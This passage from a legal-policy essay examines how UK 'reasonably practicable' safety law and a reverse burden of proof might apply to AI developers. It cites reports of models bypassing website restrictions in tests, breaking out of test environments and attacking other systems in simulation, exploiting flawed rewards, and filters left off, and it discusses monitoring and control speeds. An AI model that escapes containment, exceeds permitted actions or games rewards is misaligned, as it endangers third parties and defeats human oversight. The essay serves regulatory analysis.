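Anthropic and OpenAI made the changes behind the last row within two weeks of each other. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported Anthropic's decision after Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported OpenAI's decision on 23 October.

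Two companies are not enough to establish an industry standard. But HSE expects a business to ask what more it could do when no standard exists, and by December a British developer asking that question would almost certainly have had to consider isolation.

### Whether the developer knew more than others

A developer's own records could make its duty begin earlier, as Pretty Polly's memorandum on hearing damage did in *Baker*. AI developers hold unusually detailed records, because they can keep a transcript of everything a model does in a test. If transcripts from early 2026 showed the model repeatedly looking for ways around its limits, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that its competitors knew less.

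Training can reveal similar warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments and, during the freeze, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. It later trained a model on 80 flawed environments as an experiment. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. A company that had run this experiment before connecting a similar model to the internet would find it very hard to claim that it did not know about the risk.

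Under *Baker*, a developer seems to gain an advantage by never reading its transcripts. That advantage should be smaller in a prosecution, because employers must think deliberately about dangers that are not obvious. Published incident reports also reduce the advantage, because they tell every developer much of what only one company knew before.

### Whether later adoption proves that isolation was practicable earlier

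A prosecutor would probably point out that developers were able to isolate their models once they had been embarrassed. The claimant in *Marshall* made a similar argument about the hydraulic props and lost in both higher courts. The props' later use showed that they were available, but not that a reasonable owner would have installed them beforehand, when the danger seemed much rarer.

Later adoption is therefore good evidence that isolation was possible, but weaker evidence that it was reasonably practicable. The strength of that evidence depends on what changed in between. If a developer isolated its tests within a month using ordinary tools, it probably could have done so in the spring with modest sacrifice. If it first had to spend months building an offline substitute for the internet, the sacrifice required in the spring would have been greater. The courts in *Baker* likewise allowed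 employers time to introduce ear protectors.

A temporary suspension proves less than a permanent change, since a company may manage without live tests for a few weeks but not for a year. Another reason for caution is that companies would have a motive to delay improvements after an accident if courts treated every improvement as an admission of guilt.

### Where the two readings give different answers

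Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or one in every 47,000. At that rate, the British developer can expect about one incident a year if it carries out 47,000 runs a year. The true rate with live access is probably higher, because the review covered many kinds of test and the environments were supposed to be closed.

The other figures are invented, except HSE's £2,264,000 for a fatal injury. In this example, isolation costs £75,000 a year and prevents every incident. Nobody knows how often an incident would disrupt a hospital badly enough to kill a patient, so the table shows three possibilities. It uses a disproportion factor of 2, the figure suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry for low risks to the public.

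| Incidents that kill one patient | Value of isolation a year | Cost ÷ benefit | Gross disproportion (factor of 2) | All the circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | £4,528 | 16.6 | May refuse | Probably may refuse |
| 1 in 50 | £45,280 | 1.7 | Must isolate | Could go either way |
| 1 in 5 | £452,800 | 0.2 | Must isolate | Must isolate |

The readings differ in the middle row. An inspector who applied gross disproportion would require isolation, because £75,000 is less than twice the benefit. A court following Lord Reid could consider why the developer wanted live access. It might excuse the developer if the test was the only way to discover a dangerous ability before release. It might be stricter if the live connection only saved engineers from having to build a closed copy. It might also be stricter because the patients had not agreed to the risk and gained nothing from the test.

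That court could also ask whether isolation would create new dangers. Anthropic warns that a model often looks for other ways to finish a task when its target is offline, which makes it more likely to go beyond the test. It also admits that it relied largely on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. That reliance is close to the false sense of security that worried Lord Reid. Both problems have fairly cheap remedies, such as checking that every task can be solved and adding monitoring, so they do not justify running a test without isolation.

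If isolation stopped only half the incidents, the ratio in the middle row would rise to 3.3. The developer could then refuse isolation under a factor of 2, but not under the factor of 10 suggested for high risks to the public. The number of deaths is even less certain than the factor.

The result could also change if the precaution covered all of a developer's training and not just its cyber tests. If that cost £75 million a year, a developer applying a factor of 10 would have to do it only if it prevented more than about three deaths a year. A prosecutor could argue that it would for a model able to disrupt many hospitals at once, but not with the incident rate used in the table.

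### Whether the developer could prove that it had done enough

To meet its burden under section 40, the developer would need to address more than isolation, because prosecutors could point to the other precautions in Anthropic's rules for outside testers. Under those rules, the tester should check the configuration before a test and have the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access. Instructions to the model should state which targets and actions are allowed. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end the run if the model exceeds those limits.

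Instructions alone would be a poor defence. Safety law favours removing a danger over relying on people to behave carefully, and the case for removing it is at least as strong when a model has already acted despite signs that its target was real. HTM was acquitted after its workers did something inexplicable, but after the 2026 disclosures a developer could not easily describe a model's reckless behaviour that way.

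Monitoring is a better alternative if it works fast enough. In August OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern, but a skilled model could do a lot of damage in that time. By November OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic had by then already built a system that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect. A developer that kept live access in December and still relied on a 30-minute alert would have to explain why it had not adopted something faster.

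The developer's best evidence would be a record made before the test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training of this kind. Such a document could explain why a test needed the real internet, which safer versions the developer had tried and how quickly it could stop a run. Even after an accident, this might persuade a jury that the developer had done what was reasonably practicable. If the developer had connected the model without considering the alternatives, its position would be much like that of the National Coal Board, which lost in *Edwards* because nobody had asked whether the road needed support.

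## Whether AI law should adopt the test and the reverse burden

The 1974 Act covers the developer in the hospital example only because its test endangered patients. A legislature that also wanted to cover theft, blackouts or a model that escapes its developer's control could write "so far as is reasonably practicable" into an AI statute. It could then either copy section 40's reverse burden or leave the prosecution to prove the whole case. The argument for the standard is fairly strong, but the argument for a reverse burden in criminal trials is weaker because developers cannot yet measure some of the risks they would have to weigh.

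### What AI laws require now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to reduce risk. Article 9 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps run a power grid or screens job applications. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be acceptable.

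To a British lawyer, this wording sounds like "practicable", which ignores cost, rather than "reasonably practicable". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads Article 9 less strictly, as equivalent to the ALARP test, including gross disproportion. Teichmann relies on nearby phrases, such as the requirement that measures be "appropriate". But Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion, and the work Teichmann cites for the test is an article on investment risk. The reading is sensible, since few companies could obey a duty that ignored cost, but a European court might not accept it.

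The European Commission's 2021 draft was stricter still. It required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible", a phrase from medical-device law. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable and described what had happened with medical devices. The Commission had insisted that manufacturers reduce every risk regardless of economics. The bodies that certify devices then complained that they did not know where a manufacturer could stop. Some consultants advised their clients to put their thoughts about cost in a separate document. Companies probably still weighed cost under the strict rule, which gave them a reason to hide that they did.

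Under the final Act, a provider must keep technical documentation and show a regulator on request that its system complies. But the Act has no equivalent of section 40 that would apply when the regulator seeks to fine the provider. Article 9 does not apply to a general-purpose model as such. Developers of the most capable models must instead assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and the Act does not say how much they must spend to do this.

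American state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. The Act does not set a level of safety that the framework must achieve. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

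New South Wales has passed a workplace law that applies the words "reasonably practicable" to AI. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* explains that a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of algorithms, AI, automation or online platforms does not put workers' health and safety at risk. A separate duty covers software that allocates work. As of April 2026 the main duties were not yet in force, because SafeWork NSW first had to publish guidelines. According to a statement quoted in *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*, a note by the law firm Hamilton Locke, the duty does not restrict which systems a business can use. The duty applies to a warehouse that uses a scheduling program, for example, and does not create a new duty for the company that trained the model behind it.

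| Law | What it requires | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Reduce risk as far as technically feasible | The provider must show compliance on request, but no express rule makes it disprove a breach |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | The Attorney General must prove a violation in a civil case |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The Attorney General must prove a violation in a civil case |
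| New South Wales | Protect workers from the business's AI so far as is reasonably practicable | The prosecutor must prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that the business could reasonably have done more |

### The argument for adopting both

A court can apply the British test without knowing any probabilities. The judges in *Edwards* and *Marshall* had no figure for the chance of a roof fall. This makes the test useful for AI, because nobody has a reliable figure for many of its dangers, and some are hard to count at all. Teichmann points out that the AI Act covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy without saying how much of either is acceptable.

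Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that a reasonableness standard can make a company more trustworthy. If a company may weigh cost, it has to explain where it stopped reducing risk and why, and a regulator can check the explanation. A company that must do everything possible will still stop somewhere, but it has no principled way to explain that choice.

The test also demands more as the stakes rise. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company escapes those duties even if its model is very good at hacking. "Reasonably practicable" has no such thresholds. It would require little from the developer of a shop's chatbot and a great deal from the developer of a model that could disable a hospital.

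The duty becomes stricter as knowledge grows, without a new statute. Teichmann finds the same effect in the AI Act's references to the "state of the art". A provider may tolerate some bias in its system while nobody knows how to remove it, but not after a reliable method becomes available. In the internet-access example, disclosures by other companies greatly weakened the developer's position within nine months.

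The reverse burden has a separate justification. One of the main reasons for it in *Davies* was that the defendant knows the facts, and AI developers control an unusual amount of the evidence about their products. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. A prosecutor might obtain such evidence with a legal order, but would have to know what to ask for. A developer that bore the burden would have to produce the evidence itself or risk losing.

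It would probably present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. They think AI developers use the name without following enough of the method. In other dangerous industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use, whereas researchers on AI safety cases have mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to release.

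Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the dangers throughout its development, not only because it did not crash in tests. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made. Such a safety case would also be a poor defence under section 40, because test results for a finished model do not show why the developer rejected a safer way of training it.

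### If the possible harm is unlimited

Some people worry that AI could kill everyone. If a court treated that outcome as infinitely bad, no sacrifice that made it even slightly less likely would be disproportionate, and the only lawful course might be to stop developing AI.

But British safety law treats every death as a finite loss. At HSE's figure of £2,264,000 per death, the deaths of eight billion people would come to about £18,000 trillion. The value of a precaution is that total multiplied by the amount it reduces the probability of those deaths. The table uses the highest of the Sizewell B disproportion factors, 10.

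| Reduction in the chance of killing everyone | Value of the precaution | Most the developer must spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | £18 billion | £181 billion |
| 1 in a billion | £18 million | £181 million |
| 1 in a trillion | £18,000 | £181,000 |

The calculation leaves out future generations, whose loss many people would count as an even greater harm. It also supports a weaker form of the objection, because a one-in-a-million chance would justify spending a million times as much as a one-in-a-trillion chance, and nobody can reliably tell the two apart.

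Requiring a material risk would exclude the most fanciful dangers. At the other extreme, a legislature can ban an activity so that no court has to weigh its costs and benefits. Teichmann compares the uses that the AI Act prohibits to the top band of the ALARP model, where a risk is intolerable whatever the benefit. Elected politicians should decide whether companies may build something that could plausibly kill everyone, not a jury in a case about one missing precaution. The weighing test suits risks below the intolerable band.

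How well the test would work in AI law depends on whether experts can estimate how much a precaution reduces risk. Several independent teams could test this by estimating the effect of the same precaution on the same model, without seeing each other's answers. If their estimates usually fell within a factor of ten of each other, a court could use them. The teams could start with smaller accidents, such as models getting out of test environments, since companies have records of those.

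### If the industry sets its own standard

Under *Baker*, a company can often rely on the recognised practice of its time. In mining or construction, that practice usually reflects lessons from decades of accidents. AI developers have worked with highly capable models for only a few years. If whatever they do now becomes the standard, they will have decided for themselves what the law requires of them.

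In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there is no settled way to measure the risk that people will lose control of AI, and no shared understanding of what companies currently do about it. She thinks a useful discussion of safety standards can't begin without both.

Industry practice can also get worse. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a dispute between Anthropic's critic Nathan Calvin and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that the company's revised safety policy had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. If a court judged developers by what their competitors did, one company's retreat could reduce what the others had to do.

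Stricter wording would not solve the problem, because the test would still depend on what the industry does. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that medical-device manufacturers, who must reduce risk "as far as possible", can now use "state of the art" measures as evidence that they have done so.

British law at least limits the defence. The exceptions in *Baker* for bad practices and outdated codes would help a court reject a careless custom, if the court knew the alternatives.

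A regulator could supply that knowledge by approving a code of practice and requiring developers to publish enough detail for outsiders to criticise it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also want the people affected by AI to have a say, because deciding how much risk is acceptable is partly a moral choice. Cotra notes that competitors learn about each other's methods mainly from what they publish, so more disclosure should also help good practice spread.

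A researcher could test whether the industry would set itself a weak standard by tracking for several years whether the main developers use precautions such as offline testing and monitors that block dangerous actions. If companies usually copy each other's improvements within months, a standard based on industry practice would probably rise. But a legislature should not rely on such a standard if companies are just as quick to drop a precaution when a competitor does.

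### If developers count what they would lose

Lost profit can count as part of the sacrifice, but an AI developer could claim much larger losses. It might argue that a three-month delay would keep a useful medical model from patients, or that a less careful rival would take the lead.

Amodei's reply to Calvin contains a version of the second argument. Anthropic's strategy is to show that a company can build AI responsibly and so put pressure on others to do the same. Amodei said this works far better if the company is "at the frontier", meaning among those with the most capable models. Calvin had also criticised Anthropic for saying that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled that episode better. A court might hear a similar argument in more formal terms, since Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section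 on the benefits of its operating at the frontier (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

The argument may be right as policy, but it would be dangerous as a legal excuse. Every developer could claim that taking a precaution would cause harm by letting its rivals get ahead. The more reckless the rivals, the more harm it could claim, and the fewer precautions it would have to take.

A general duty would remove part of the problem, since rivals in the same country would have to take the same precautions. Competition with foreign companies would remain. A statute could address this by requiring courts to ignore a developer's position relative to its competitors, much as HSE already ignores whether a business can afford a measure. If a government thought national security required an exception, it could grant one openly.

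Losses to the public are different. If a precaution would delay a life-saving treatment, a court should be able to count the lives lost to the delay, much as a judge in *Latimer* considered the wider effects of closing the factory. But it should also ask how likely the treatment is to emerge and whether the developer could release the medical tool without the dangerous abilities.

Researchers could partly test Amodei's claim by checking whether rivals adopted Anthropic's safety measures more often when its models were ahead, and by looking at what happened to companies that paused. OpenAI's records should show whether it lost customers or fell behind technically because of its autumn pause.

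### If developers do not understand their own models

The argument from *Davies* assumes that the defendant knows the facts or can easily find them. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes a "responsibility gap" that arises partly because a developer cannot predict what an AI agent will do. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with little supervision. Krook proposes strict liability offences, which need no proof of fault, for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Nobody would then have to prove what was reasonably practicable, but a developer that had taken every sensible precaution could still be guilty.

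Developers also sometimes lack basic facts about their own operations. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of tests that had internet access. The company found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

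The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a longer failure, in which filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on Anthropic's chats with contractors for 11 months. A company that takes that long to correct a gap in its own safeguards does not have perfect knowledge of them.

Still, a developer can discover these facts by looking. Anthropic had the missing transcripts and found the incident once it assembled them. An outside prosecutor would have found this much harder. The assumption in *Davies* is largely sound for questions about configuration, monitoring, cost and rejected precautions.

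The argument for the reverse burden is less sound for a model's hidden tendencies, because having all the evidence does little to help a developer that cannot tell what it means. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, answer that unpredictable behaviour by agents is foreseeable. After so many published incidents, a company that uses agents ought to know that they may exceed their instructions, even if it cannot predict how. This argument fits the approach to foreseeability in *Tangerine*, but it establishes only that some risk exists. The developer would still have to estimate the size of that risk before it could show that a precaution was too burdensome.

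A reverse burden might give developers a reason to learn more about risks. The rule in *Baker* can reward ignorance, but ignorance would not help a developer that bore the burden, because the developer could not weigh a risk it had never examined. However, if the science is not yet good enough, even a developer that investigates thoroughly may fail to prove its case.

An experiment could help measure the developer's advantage. One team would secretly train a model to have a dangerous tendency. The developer's own staff and a group of outside experts would then try to find it, with the same access to the model. If the staff did much better, a real difference in expertise would support the reverse burden. If both groups did equally well, the developer's advantage would come from its access to the evidence, and the law could give others that access without reversing the burden. If both usually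 failed, it would be unfair to convict a developer for failing to prove something that nobody can yet reliably find out.

### How a developer's proof might fare

Anthropic's published risk reports are the closest thing so far to the proof a developer would have to offer. The *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, on eight main claims. One is that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Some of the supporting claims are only that a problem is "somewhat unlikely". The company also admits that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. It rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in February.

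METR's staff assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

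The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A developer in this position might do better in court than the criticism suggests. A defendant under section 40 has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, so the developer would not have to rule out misalignment with confidence. A jury that shared METR's opinion would accept that the risk was probably low.

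That would not be enough for an acquittal, because even a low risk can justify a useful precaution if it is cheap. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A prosecutor would ask what better monitoring would have cost. The developer could be convicted, even if everyone agreed that the risk was low, unless it showed that the cost was far too high for the benefit.

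The proof would also go out of date. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do serious damage, the developer needs a new argument for each more capable model.

METR has had similar doubts about other parts of Anthropic's case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from an earlier model was very low, but found some of the supporting claims weak. METR relied partly on the model's first weeks in public use, which had passed without a major incident, but a developer does not have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. By November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's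 Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A reviewer can therefore agree with a developer's conclusion without thinking the developer has proved it. If the prosecution has to prove that a missing precaution was practicable, a gap in the developer's proof does little harm to its defence. Under section 40, which puts the burden on the developer, the same gap can lead to a conviction. A mock trial would be a cheap way to find out how often that would happen. Experienced judges or jurors could read a real risk report and METR's review of it, hear about one disputed precaution, and reach a verdict under each burden of proof.

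### If the offence is too vague

People should be able to tell whether an act is a crime before they do it. A developer today could not be sure from the words "reasonably practicable" whether it may test a model on the live internet. The dispute over gross disproportion adds to the uncertainty, and someone who guesses wrong could go to prison.

Employers have faced this uncertainty since 1974, but they also have HSE's guidance, approved codes and many decided cases. AI developers have very little of this. A precise list of required measures would be clearer, but it would soon be out of date. For the same reason, Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn successful safety arguments into fixed rules. A safety case is valuable because its argument is fitted to the particular system.

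A legislature could keep the flexible standard and soften the consequences of misjudging it. The law could require a regulator to issue a notice first, so that only a developer that ignored the notice would commit a crime. For a first breach, it could impose a financial penalty through a civil case, as California and New York do. It could also limit prison to people who knew about a serious danger and ignored it.

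A lawsuit in California may soon provide some guidance. Blycha and colleagues describe the state's claim, filed on 16 November 2026, that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to explain which safeguards a developer should have had. British lawyers could learn from that reasoning, although an American civil case will not establish what "reasonably practicable" means in UK law.

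How serious the objection is depends on how much informed people disagree about what the law requires. A regulator could give the same ten hypothetical cases to inspectors, engineers and developers' lawyers, and ask which precautions the law required in each. If they agreed on eight or nine, the standard would be clear enough for most purposes. If they agreed on only five, it would be wrong to make a breach punishable by prison before the regulator had published detailed guidance.

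### Four ways to combine the standard and the burden

A law can adopt the standard without reversing the burden of proof. New South Wales once made employers prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. When it adopted the model Australian law in 2011, it kept the standard and moved the burden to the prosecution.

A legislature could also choose the ordinary standard of reasonable care. California's legislature chose it for AI in 2024, in SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. Under either standard, the law could place the burden of proof on the authorities or on the developer.

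An invented example shows how they differ. A developer did not install a faster monitoring system, which would have cost £2 million. The court is unsure how much harm the system would have prevented. It thinks there is a 40% chance that the benefit would have been worth more than £2 million, and a 70% chance that it would have been worth more than about £670,000, a third of the cost.

Suppose reasonable care requires a precaution when its benefit exceeds its cost, and "reasonably practicable" requires one unless its cost exceeds three times its benefit. The court is then 40% confident that reasonable care required the system and 70% confident that the system was reasonably practicable. The prosecution needs about 95% confidence in a criminal trial, while a regulator seeking a civil penalty needs just over 50%.

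| Standard | Who bears the burden | Similar law | Criminal trial | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Prosecution or regulator | An employee's duty under section 7 of the 1974 Act | Not guilty | No penalty |
| Reasonable care | Developer | The "due diligence" defence in British food law | Not guilty | No penalty |
| Reasonably practicable | Prosecution or regulator | Safety law in New South Wales | Not guilty | Penalty |
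| Reasonably practicable | Developer | Sections 2, 3 and 40 of the 1974 Act | Guilty | Penalty |

In the criminal column, only the British combination of the test and the reverse burden leads to a conviction. A legislature that copied the test but left the burden of proof on the prosecution would get a much weaker criminal law than the 1974 Act.

In a civil case the standard matters more than the burden. The regulator wins under "reasonably practicable" whichever side has the burden, because a 70% probability is well above half. A civil penalty therefore achieves most of what a reverse burden does, without convicting anyone who the jury thinks might have done enough. The burden would still decide cases where the evidence was evenly balanced or the regulator could not get the evidence.

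The example also depends on requiring gross disproportion. If Lord Mance was right in *Baker* that the balance is nearly the same as in negligence, the last two rows would give the same results as the first two, and adopting "reasonably practicable" would change very little. An AI statute should therefore specify whether the cost must be grossly disproportionate, rather than leave the question to the courts again.

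On present evidence, the third combination looks best for AI, with civil penalties for most breaches. It keeps the demanding standard, but developers would not be convicted for failing to prove things that nobody yet knows how to measure. Its weakness is that the regulator has to get the evidence. A new law in New South Wales offers one way to deal with this. Officials with entry permits, usually from trade unions, will be able to require a business to help them inspect a digital system that they suspect breaks the rules, if they give at least 48 hours' notice.

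An AI regulator would need stronger powers than that, including access to transcripts and internal risk assessments. The law could also place an evidential burden on developers to explain why they had not taken a precaution the regulator had identified.

The fourth combination would become more attractive if these powers failed. After a few years, a legislature could check how often the regulator had dropped a case because it could not obtain or understand the developer's evidence. If that had happened often, and developers had become much better at measuring what their models might do, the reasons in *Davies* would apply to them more fully than they do now.
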